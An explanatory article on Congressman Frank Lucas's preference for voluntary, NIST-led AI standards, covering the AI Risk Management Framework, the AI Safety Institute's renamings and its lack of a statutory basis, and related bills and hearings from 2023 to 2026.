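# Frank Lucas on AI standards and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute

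## Frank Lucas, NIST and the difference between a standard and a regulation

Frank Lucas is a Republican congressman from Oklahoma who chaired the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee) in 2023 and 2024. He wanted voluntary standards for artificial intelligence to come first, urged caution about binding rules, and supported a law to establish a small AI center with no power to regulate. The evidence for these positions comes from his own statements as chairman, a letter he signed with other members, and the work of the committee and its staff.

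All three positions involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate AI companies. Lucas's request depends on what NIST publishes and how much legal force those publications have, and people often confuse the terms involved.

### Lucas's committees

House Republicans chose Lucas to lead the Science Committee for the Congress that began in January 2023, as the Office of Rep. Frank Lucas announced in *Congressman Lucas Returns to House Agriculture Committee* (2023). He had served in the House since 1994 and had chaired the Agriculture Committee from 2011 to 2015. The Science Committee writes and oversees the laws that govern NIST, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the National Weather Service and much of the Energy Department's research. The Appropriations Committee controls their funding,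 and the Energy and Commerce Committee handles most questions of consumer protection and commerce. On AI, a Science chairman could hold hearings, direct research programs and legislate about NIST, but could do little alone to regulate companies.

Lucas gave up the chair in January 2025 because of Republican term limits, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *119th Congress*. He had been chair for two years, but the party's three-term limit also counts time as a committee's senior minority member, a post Lucas took in 2019. Brian Babin of Texas succeeded him. Lucas also left the committee. The list of Republican members in the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Welcomes New Returning SST Members for the 119th Congress* does not include him.

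Lucas's committee work since then has been in finance and farming. The Financial Services Committee put Lucas in charge of a task force on monetary policy and the Treasury market, and on its subcommittees for capital markets and for national security and illicit finance (Office of Rep. Frank Lucas, *Lucas to Chair Task Force on Monetary Policy, Treasury Market Resilience*, 2025). On the Agriculture Committee, Lucas became chair of the conservation, research and biotechnology subcommittee and joined the one on commodity markets and digital assets (Office of Rep. Frank Lucas, *Lucas to Chair Conservation Subcommittee*). Neither committee oversees NIST. Lucas can still vote on an AI bill on the House floor but no longer sits on the committee that would normally draft one about NIST.

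### What NIST does, and what its documents can compel

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff work out how to measure things reliably, and they have applied that skill to computing for decades. They began evaluating automated fingerprint systems in the 1960s and later took on face recognition. In autumn 2023, Elham Tabassi, who then led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, described these evaluations to two subcommittees of Lucas's committee in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. She also described the agency's shared test collections for search engines. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without them American internet users would have spent 3.5 billion more hours searching between 1999 and 2009. NIST was assessing its own program, but the figure illustrates how the agency expects to have influence, which is by producing tests that researchers and companies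 use because they are useful.

NIST's best-known AI publication is voluntary guidance, which an organization may follow or ignore without legal penalty. The agency has issued similar guidance on cybersecurity and privacy.

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document developed through an open process, usually under a private standards body. Experts from companies, governments and universities debate drafts until they reach general agreement. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organizations should manage their AI systems, was developed this way. Such a standard is binding only where a law or contract makes it so. For instance, a private association writes the National Electrical Code, and American electricians have to follow it because states and cities have written it into law. NIST takes part in developing consensus standards but does not control the process. Tabassi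 served as Federal AI Standards Coordinator, a job that involved sharing information between agencies and industry about which AI standards they needed, and NIST helps federal agencies agree on a position before they go into a standards body.

A regulation is a legal requirement enforced by penalties. Under federal credit rules, for example, a lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. A lender that ignores the rule risks lawsuits and action by regulators.

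The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Lucas praised as chairman, is voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and handling the risks of AI systems. NIST released it in January 2023. NIST settled the final text, and no standards body voted on it, but people often call it a standard, understandably, because the word is in NIST's name and NIST consulted others during the drafting. It held workshops, published a formal request for information and circulated drafts, and Tabassi described the drafting as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". The AI RMF also differs in content from a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, against which an auditor can certify a company. It is a set of outcomes that organizations can pursue to whatever degree suits them, and NIST issues no certificate for it.

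### The law behind the AI RMF

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act became law on January 1, 2021, as one division of a much larger defense bill, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It added a section to the statutes that govern NIST, requiring the agency to work with other public and private organizations to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI within two years, and to update it from time to time.

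Congress asked NIST for common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and bias, and for case studies of the framework in use. It forbade NIST to require anyone to use particular technology products. It also told NIST to incorporate voluntary consensus standards, which suggests that Congress didn't consider the framework itself to be one. NIST published the AI RMF a few weeks after the two-year deadline.

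So the framework's voluntary character was Congress's decision. NIST could not have made it compulsory, even if its staff had wanted to.

### The four functions, in a bank

NIST organized the AI RMF into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing concerns the whole organization, while the other three apply mostly to a particular AI system. Suppose a mid-sized bank wants to buy a model that scores personal loan applications, with a loan officer making the final decision.

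The bank's work under "govern" starts before anyone looks at this model. Its directors decide who answers for AI systems, how much risk the bank will accept and who may switch a system off. Because the bank is buying the model from a vendor, it also needs a policy on what vendors must disclose and a plan in case the vendor's product fails.

To "map" the risks, the bank writes down what the model is for and whom it could hurt. It might allow the model for small personal loans but not for mortgages. It also looks up the laws that apply and asks where the vendor's training data came from. Tabassi distinguished systemic, computational and human sources of bias, and a loan model could have all three. Old lending records may reflect a history of excluding certain neighborhoods. The data may include too few young applicants for the model to score them accurately. A busy loan officer may also treat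 a low score as the decision when the bank meant it as a reason to look more closely, and retraining the model wouldn't fix that.

"Measure" is the testing stage. The bank runs the model on its own past applications and compares the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. The model might give a failing score to 6 of every 100 people who repaid overall, but to 14 of every 100 who repaid in one district. An overall accuracy figure would not show this gap. Tabassi told Congress that accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy a system, and that the tolerance for error falls as the possible harm rises. The bank also checks whether it can explain an individual score, and it plans to repeat the tests after launch, since a model trained on data from good years may do badly in a recession.

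The bank then has to "manage" what it found. It could send the model back to the vendor, restrict it to approving loans while people review every refusal, accept the gap and record why, or drop the purchase. If it goes ahead, it monitors results, sets up a way for applicants to complain, and returns to the earlier steps when something changes.

The AI RMF sets no limit on the gap between districts, so the bank chooses its own. NIST has no rule requiring a bank to do any of this exercise. A bank that skipped it would still have to explain each rejection to the applicant under the credit regulations, whether a person or a model made the decision.

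By the time of Tabassi's testimony, NIST had supplemented the framework with a playbook of suggested actions and an online resource center. About 1,000 volunteers had joined a working group to adapt the AI RMF to generative AI, which produces text and images.

### One institute, three names

The AI Safety Institute was created after the AI RMF and had a different legal origin. The Biden administration announced it on November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. The administration placed the institute at NIST to evaluate AI systems and develop guidance on their safety, but the institute had no regulatory authority. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, the institute began with a budget of $10 million, gathered a consortium of more than 280 members, and signed agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and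 OpenAI in August 2024.

On June 3, 2025, the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the center remained part of the agency and would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) still divided its AI work between CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, where Tabassi had worked.

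The center has since been renamed, and NIST's page on it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows from an executive order of late September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. No dated announcement of the new name has come to light, but NIST last updated its *Careers at CAISSI* page on September 30, 2026, so the name was probably in use by then.

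The work has remained voluntary under the new name. NIST describes CAISSI as a research unit that reports to the agency's director and evaluates companies' most capable models before release, if the companies agree. NIST says these evaluations should focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It still asks for public comments when producing guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft dated November 24, invited comments until February 22, 2027, on how to measure uplift, which is roughly how much better people perform a task with AI than without it.

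### Why a statute matters

Congress did not vote on either name change, and did not have to, because no act of Congress had established the institute. Commerce Department officials set it up under general powers that the department and NIST already had, and later officials can use the same powers to rename such a body, merge it with another or close it. Congress can slow them down, for example by requiring notice before an agency reorganizes an office, but the executive branch initiates these changes.

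Codifying a body means passing an act of Congress to establish it in law when it has existed only by executive decision. In 2024, Lucas backed a bill to do this for the institute's work. A president who wants to abolish a body established by statute needs Congress to change the law.

The AI RMF already has some of that protection, since the 2020 Act requires NIST to maintain a framework, but the Act does not protect every word of the text. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, a revision that needs no new law. Trump could also change the vocabulary of agency websites through the "Super Intelligence" order, but not the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is in the chapter of federal law that the 2020 Act created. As Giella noted, the order defines the new term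 by pointing to that definition.

Codifying a body in law does not fund it. An authorization creates a program or caps what Congress may provide for it, while an appropriation supplies the money. Congress might authorize $20 million a year for an AI center and then appropriate $5 million, or nothing. A body can also have a budget without a statute of its own, as the AI Safety Institute did. It could hire staff and test models for as long as the money and the administration's support lasted. The Science Committee that Lucas chaired could write an authorization for the institute, but he would still have needed the appropriators to fund it.

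## Why Lucas prefers voluntary standards led by NIST

### The argument in Lucas's launch message

On January 26, 2023, the day NIST released the AI RMF, Lucas recorded a short message for the launch event. The script, in the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is mostly thanks and congratulations, but it contains his whole case for voluntary standards. He argued that NIST's guidance is useful to the people who need it because NIST worked openly and from the bottom up. The message implies that organizations adopt guidance they find useful. As they do, Lucas said, the risks of AI will fall and American companies will compete better.

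Lucas had a stake in the framework. He called it a central pillar of the 2020 Act, which came out of the Science Committee. He also thanked NIST for being "industry's laboratory".

His claim about openness has the best support. His message names only the groups that contributed (government, universities and industry), but the drafting record supports the claim. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists three workshops, and the public commented on a concept paper and two drafts. The work began in July 2021, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, so it took about 18 months.

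Lucas then said that this approach "ensures" the practices are useful, but this was only an assertion, because nobody had yet used the finished framework. Openness probably helps, since a hospital or a bank can tell NIST when a draft makes no sense for it. But a long consultation can also produce text so general that everyone can accept it, and the AI RMF may be an example, since it sets no thresholds.

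Consultation is slow, too. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST released its companion guidance on generative AI on July 26, 2024, about twenty months after ChatGPT appeared. The people NIST consults about consensus standards have repeatedly said that AI standards need to come faster without losing rigor. Since 2025 NIST has been testing "zero drafts", in which its staff write a thorough first version of a standard and give it to a private standards body, hoping to speed agreement.

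Lucas said only that he looked forward to seeing adoption begin, which was reasonable on the first day. He was more confident about the two results, but offered no evidence for either. The claim about competitiveness is less obvious, because managing risk costs money that a careless rival can save. It holds only if customers prefer products from companies that manage risk well, or if those companies avoid expensive failures.

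### The quarrel over the AI Bill of Rights

A week before the launch, Lucas had complained to the White House about a competing document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, had published it in October 2022. Like the AI RMF, the Blueprint was voluntary. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems.

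Lucas and James Comer of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, a letter dated January 19, according to ExecutiveGov. It followed a December call between their staff and OSTP, the law firm Akin noted in *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023). The letter contained 17 questions. According to MeriTalk, the two chairmen wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's framework "in numerous instances", including on how to define AI and on the principles for trustworthy systems. They also called the Blueprint "inconsistent and duplicative".

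Heather Vaughan, the committee's communications director, told reporters that committee staff put most weight on the definitions, according to FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework*. She also said she hoped the White House would declare NIST's guidance the tool that industry and government should use, though both remarks were hers rather than Lucas's.

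The definitions do differ. NIST's covers systems that, for a given set of objectives, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. OSTP's Blueprint covers "automated systems", which include any computerized process that collects data or interacts with people. A door system that logs when each employee badges in would fall under the Blueprint, although it makes no predictions or recommendations.

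Prabhakar replied that the documents "are not contradictory", according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She wrote that the Blueprint did not define AI and covered a broader set of systems. Her reasoning holds, since two documents can cover different ground without disagreeing. She added that both would protect intellectual property when outsiders get access to a system to evaluate it, and the Blueprint passage that FedScoop quoted supports her.

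Lucas's own statement to FedScoop was more modest than the letter. He said discrepancies between NIST's guidance and other White House documents "can create confusion for industry". That is plausible, because a company that wanted to follow both documents would have to work out which of its systems each one covered. But Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon Web Services, told FedScoop that she saw inconsistencies and wasn't sure they had massive implications, because neither document was binding. She said definitions matter much more once they carry legal requirements or liability. Her point is a little awkward for Lucas, because the voluntary status he values in the AI RMF also limited the damage a second document could do.

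The complaint about conflicting principles looks weak when the NIST and OSTP lists are compared, and "duplicative" was a fairer word than "inconsistent". Four of OSTP's five principles have close counterparts among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework, which include safety, privacy, explainability and fairness with harmful bias managed. Only the human alternative, meaning a person to turn to instead of the automated system, has no obvious match.

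Lucas and Comer had the stronger argument about process. They acknowledged that the administration had collected input for a year, but NIST had held workshops, issued open requests for information and released several public drafts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had already protested that OSTP's only formal request for information concerned biometrics (identifying people by their faces or fingerprints), not AI in general. Alondra Nelson of OSTP gave the administration's side at NIST's launch event, in remarks the White House published. She listed panel discussions, listening sessions, meetings and a request for information. That is real consultation, but her list includes no public drafts for people to correct.

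Nelson also addressed the letter's question about whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST. She said NIST "was at the table" for the Blueprint, OSTP gave extensive input on the AI RMF, and a former member of the NIST team had moved to OSTP on loan. She called the two documents complementary and said the Blueprint covered one category of risk, threats to people's rights. Her account is the White House's own version, but it is specific, and the published parts of the letter don't contradict it.

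Lucas wanted the White House to give the AI RMF precedence over the Blueprint because Congress had ordered the AI RMF but not the Blueprint. His committee wrote that order. The White House recommended using the two documents together.

### Two bills from September 2024

By the end of his chairmanship, Lucas could put this preference into legislation. On September 11, 2024, the House Science Committee marked up nine AI bills, including H.R. 9497, which would codify the AI Safety Institute's work under another name. "They don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements," Lucas said in his opening statement, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024). In the committee's press release that day, he praised the bills for advancing AI "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations". Neither remark rules out regulation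 that he might consider necessary.

H.R. 9466 shows most clearly how Lucas expected voluntary standards to work. He compared the bill to nutrition labels, which give standard information about food at a glance. He said the bill would create a similar way to share information about how an AI system was made, its training data, its performance and its risks.

Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Under the *AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), NIST would have had to do the following, if Congress supplied the money:

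- write and periodically update voluntary guidance on developing, releasing and assessing AI systems
- define methods for deciding how much risk is reasonable in different uses
- catalog the ways developers describe their systems' safety, security, fairness and other characteristics, with advice on using each one
- brief the House and Senate science committees within 18 months.

The catalog could have covered, for example, where a dataset came from, whether it included personal information, and what outside testers had done. The bill largely let NIST decide what to include and when to update the AI RMF. It forbade NIST to require particular technology products and required nothing of developers. Baird told the committee that the guidelines would have "no force of law behind them". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) found no mandate on the private sector and estimated the cost at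 about $1 million over five years.

The comparison with nutrition labels is weaker than it sounds because federal law requires the labels on most packaged food and prescribes their format, so shoppers can compare two cereals. Under H.R. 9466, a developer could have published everything on NIST's list, only the favorable parts, or nothing. Developers with the worst results would have had the most reason to publish nothing.

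Supporters of the bill also differed over what should come after it. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, called the bill an essential step and said "there may be a need for some regulation" at some point, informed by NIST's work. Lucas replied that she was "entirely correct", but she had just finished by praising the committee's efficiency that morning, so his reply is weak evidence that he agreed about regulation. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9466, the AI Development Practices Act* (2024) page lists endorsements from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies.

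Lucas brought the bill to a vote but did not cosponsor it. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists seven Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans on its *AI Development Practices Act* page. Lucas sponsored or cosponsored at least two of the other bills that day.

Two weeks later the committee approved H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, had introduced with one Republican and one other Democrat. One of its two parts concerned the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalog of known security flaws in software. NIST would have had to identify where the database is unsuitable for flaws in AI systems, develop procedures for handling those flaws, and begin adding them to the database as far as practicable.

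The other part concerned incidents in which AI systems cause harm or come under attack, and it was more tentative than the bill's title suggested. NIST would have had to gather companies, researchers, civil society groups and agencies to "consider" a process for voluntary reporting. The group would have agreed on definitions and judged whether tracking incidents was worth the cost, and NIST would have reported to Congress within three years. Creating a reporting system after that was optional. The bill gave NIST no new enforcement power. Lucas said little about the bill. In a House Science Committee statement on the day's four bills, he said the research and technology legislation would "update critical AI guidance at NIST".

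Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who cosponsored H.R. 9720, told Axios he would fight for time on the House floor. Both bills expired without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

NIST has since taken up much of the work without either bill. In May 2026 it brought together more than 400 people to discuss managing AI incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In July 2026 it published draft templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, which are close to the nutrition labels Lucas had described. A statute would have added deadlines and a duty to continue under a less interested administration.

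Lucas's former committee, the House Science Committee, has returned to both subjects without him. In June 2026 it approved a bill on voluntary templates for documenting AI models by 35 votes to 0 and a bill on reporting AI flaws by 29 to 0. The second bill would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting program, while H.R. 9720 would only have had NIST study one.

### Developers who ignore the guidance

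In 2023 Lucas looked forward to seeing organizations adopt the AI RMF. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, 33% of organizations named the AI RMF as an influence on their responsible AI practices. Slightly more (36%) named ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. The most common answer, at 60%, was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Over the same year, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%.

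A third is a respectable result for voluntary guidance, and it suggests that such guidance can spread, as Lucas's argument requires. But it is well short of general adoption, and naming the framework as an influence is much easier than carrying out its tests. The survey, which Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey, had nearly 500 respondents in various regions, according to MUFG (2026), so the figure is not an American adoption rate. The AI RMF was also a new entry in the 2025 results, so there is no trend to examine yet.

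Evidence about what organizations do is less encouraging. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, only 12% of respondents said their organization had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system that goes wrong, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. Deciding who can switch a system off is among the AI RMF's basic recommendations, though the poll did not test the framework itself.

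Some of these organizations may simply be behind. In the Stanford figures, the main obstacles were knowledge gaps (59%) and budget (48%). Voluntary guidance from NIST is a sensible way to address the knowledge gaps, but it is much less effective with a developer that understands the guidance and declines to follow it.

Lucas's argument depends on the guidance being useful, but guidance can be useful to society without being useful to the company that would pay for it. A bank that tests its loan model partly protects itself, because it loses money on bad loans, but a developer whose model helps a stranger commit fraud may bear very little of the loss. Voluntary guidance is likely to work worst in cases like the developer's, which neither the 2023 message nor the two 2024 bills address.

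Some states have gone further than NIST, whose standards developers can ignore without penalty. California, for example, has passed laws that require AI developers to file information on catastrophic risks and on their training data, as Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* noted.

### The order to revise the framework

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to cut references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, which created a different problem for Lucas's argument. NIST now has a notice above the original text that a revised version is in progress, with no date given.

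Lucas trusted the framework because NIST had developed it through an open process, which he praised. In this case, the White House chose some of the changes in advance, and companies and researchers did not ask for these cuts through that process. NIST may still consult on the other changes.

Michael Kratsios, who now directs OSTP, defended the instruction before a Science subcommittee in January 2026. Roll Call reported that he wanted NIST to concentrate on the science of measurement and said that "inserting political rhetoric" into its work devalued and corrupted it. He may be right that some passages had more to do with politics than with measurement, but an open process could have tested that. NIST could publish the proposed cuts and ask the framework's users whether they rely on those passages.

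The effect of the cuts will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The AI RMF warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it lists fairness among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. If NIST reads the instruction narrowly, it would delete some phrases but keep the advice that helps a bank check whether its loan model fails more often in one district than another, though a broader reading could remove that advice as well.

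Lucas has made no known statement on the instruction. He had left the Science Committee six months before the White House issued it, and his silence is not evidence of approval or disapproval. In 2023 he and Comer criticized a Democratic White House for publishing AI guidance without the workshops and public drafts that NIST had used. The same objection would apply if the AI RMF were revised without public drafts, but it isn't known whether Lucas would raise it against a Republican White House.

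## Lucas's case against hurried rules and hurried safety research

Lucas's dispute with the White House over the AI Bill of Rights was partly about process, and he raised the same objection on larger matters over the next sixteen months. In 2023 he told Congress not to write AI rules before it knew how to write good ones. That December he and five colleagues raised a similar concern that NIST might fund AI safety research too hastily. By May 2024 he was worried about the deadlines President Biden had given the agency.

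### Safeguards "without overregulation"

The House Science Committee held a hearing on AI on June 22, 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. Lucas said in his opening statement that Congress had to invest strategically, build a workforce and "establish proper safeguards without overregulation", according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He did not say which safeguards were proper or give an example of overregulation.

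Much of the statement was about China. Lucas cited a Stanford ranking of universities by the number of AI papers they published, in which Chinese universities took the first nine places and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came tenth. He argued that the country that led in AI would have a decisive economic and military advantage. The Washington Times (2023) led its report with his warning against copying Beijing's industrial policy.

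The ranking is a reason to fund research, but it has little bearing on regulation. Lucas's statement included no evidence that safety rules had slowed American developers, and in 2023 the United States had few AI rules that could have slowed them. He also said that progress did not have to require sacrificing safety, security, fairness or transparency.

Later in the hearing, Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher then at Harvard, whether ethical guidelines for AI would be voluntary, and Chowdhury said yes. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed the point, she started to make an exception for high-risk and high-impact cases, but he interrupted: "We don't do voluntary here in Congress." It is unclear from Lucas's phrase about proper safeguards whether he would have accepted her exception.

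He was more explicit that October, at the joint subcommittee hearing where Tabassi described NIST's work. In a statement on the House Science Committee's website, Lucas said that rushing to regulate could damage innovation and American leadership, and that Congress first had to know what "tools and resources" it needed. He then criticized three groups he thought were going about it badly.

Lucas said the European Union was taking a "particularly prescriptive approach", but conceded that the United States could not afford to fall too far behind other nations. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which sets legal requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. This gave some support to Lucas's fear that rules would be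 written before the tools for meeting them were ready, although the EU's ability to propose a delay suggests that such a mistake can be corrected.

Lucas complained that the Senate was holding "confidential meetings with big tech companies", which he called an end run around the normal committee process. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had begun a series of closed forums that September with technology executives and labor and civil rights leaders. The complaint about secrecy was fair, but the Senate had not abandoned its committees. The Washington Times had reported in June that the Judiciary Committee alone had held several AI hearings, on subjects including privacy and intellectual property.

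Lucas also said the White House was issuing reports, bills of rights and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly" when it should have been building on NIST's framework. He said this before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the broad AI order of October 30. That order gave NIST a large share of the work, and Lucas later said he was pleased that the administration recognized the agency's expertise.

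Near the end of the October statement, Lucas said, "I'm not arguing that we shouldn't regulate the development of AI at all." He wanted Congress to approach any new requirements "methodically and openly". By his own account, he objected to the timing and the procedure, and left open what the rules should eventually require.

### The letter about research money

Lucas and five other members wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on December 14, 2023, when the AI Safety Institute was six weeks old and planned to pay outside groups for research. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, led the letter with Lucas. The other signers were the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees: Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee. The letter is therefore bipartisan, and its wording can't be credited to Lucas alone.

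The members were unhappy about how NIST seemed to be choosing its partners. In Politico's report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023), Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said NIST personnel had told committee staff on November 2 that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on November 17 or when it briefed congressional staff on December 11. The members sent their letter three days after that briefing.

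They also doubted the quality of the research NIST might fund. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes their description of AI safety findings as "often self-referential". The worry is that researchers in a small field cite one another's reports without criticism from outside experts, so a mistake in one report can pass into the next. The members added that the field disagreed about its scope and definitions, and that some outside groups "hide behind secrecy" or "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

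Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) listed the kinds of projects the members did not want NIST to fund, including research that does little to reduce risks and evaluation methods that don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A footnote to the letter cited a report on AI and biological threats by RAND, a large policy research organization, as an example of work without academic peer review.

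The members asked for a staff briefing on the grant process and the likely use of the money. They expected NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. They opened by applauding the agency's AI work and did not ask it to stop funding AI safety research. Two months later, Lofgren, Stevens and Obernolte joined a request for an additional $10 million for the institute. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) does not list Lucas among the signers.

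Politico reported that RAND was one of the two expected recipients, citing two unnamed sources: an AI researcher, and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. The policy professional's employer may have had its own interest in who helped design AI tests. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny RAND's involvement, and she did not identify the other group. RAND did not answer questions about a partnership.

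If the report was right, RAND was an awkward choice for NIST. Its senior staff had contributed heavily to Executive Order 14110, and that year it had received more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity work from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to catastrophic risks. Critics told Politico that the movement overstated those risks and had close ties to leading AI companies. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had testified before Lucas at the June hearing.

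NIST answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". A spokesperson would not say what staff had told the committee on November 2. NIST's answer is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's account, unless the agency changed its plans in the weeks between.

The members were right to question the process. An agency that awards research money without a competition should explain why, particularly when the recipient helped write the order that created the work.

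The members' criticism of the science had merit too, but the lack of peer review was a weak reason to single out AI safety. Researchers across AI routinely publish before review, since a journal can take longer to review a paper than a company takes to replace the model it describes. RAND's later work also complicates the footnote's example. In an experiment it published in January 2024, some teams planned a biological attack with the help of a language model and others had only the internet, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The members had reason to be wary of early claims about AI and bioweapons, but RAND tested the danger and published a result that made it look smaller.

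### Deadlines for a small agency

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST a long list of tasks. The agency had to write guidelines for evaluating AI systems and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also had to adapt the AI RMF to generative AI and work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to make testing environments available. Much of the guidance was due within 270 days.

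Lucas questioned this timetable on May 22, 2024, when Locascio came before the committee. He said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024) that NIST was "mighty" but small and that its resources were "spread exceptionally thin". The agency was already overseeing $50 billion in federal semiconductor funding, and he feared the new duties would draw attention away from its core programs. "But this work should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right," he said, in almost the same words as the December letter.

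In the same statement, Lucas warned that long review timelines could waste the semiconductor money, so he was not recommending delay for everything NIST did. It makes sense to want different speeds for paying for a factory and writing guidance in a young science.

NIST met the main deadline, publishing the generative AI guidance exactly 270 days after Biden signed the order. The same day, it released a first draft on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, covering dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. The institute put out a revised draft for comment in January 2025. The deadline had not forced NIST to skip consultation, the part of its method Lucas valued most. It is harder to tell whether other NIST programs suffered, as he had feared.

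### How much Congress would need to know

Lofgren told the June 2023 hearing that regulation of AI "may be necessary", though she too wanted to leave room for innovation. She thought existing laws could deal with some risks while others might need new rules. Her position that day was not far from Lucas's. Neither said at what point Congress should act, but the omission matters more for Lucas because he was the one asking others to wait.

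Lucas came closest to setting a condition in his remark about tools and resources, but he did not list the tools, set a date or describe a harm serious enough to end the wait. Without such details, a supporter of his position can always respond to new evidence by asking for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published in September 2026, warned of this outcome for voluntary arrangements in general. It argued that they were never meant to be permanent, and that treating them as permanent could produce a decade of commitments without enforceable accountability.

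The December letter said that developing new evaluation suites, with suitable measures of trustworthiness for successive language models, "could itself take years". It was right. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on automated tests that NIST's center, by then called CAISI, published in January 2026, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

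The remaining problems are basic. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the center, says that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measure. For instance, a developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test shows only how often it answers a set of math problems correctly. Some published results have no error bars. Others lack a human baseline, so a reader learns how accurate an AI diagnostic tool is but not whether a doctor would do better. The paper also lists as an open question how well tests before release predict a model's behavior afterwards.

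NIST kept working on these problems through 2026:

- In February, NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus among an international network of government institutes on automated evaluations.
- In July, NIST announced a program that tests volunteered models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Hidden data makes it less likely that a model has met the answers in training.
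- In August it released a draft four-stage method for organizations that want to design their own evaluations, with comments open until October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

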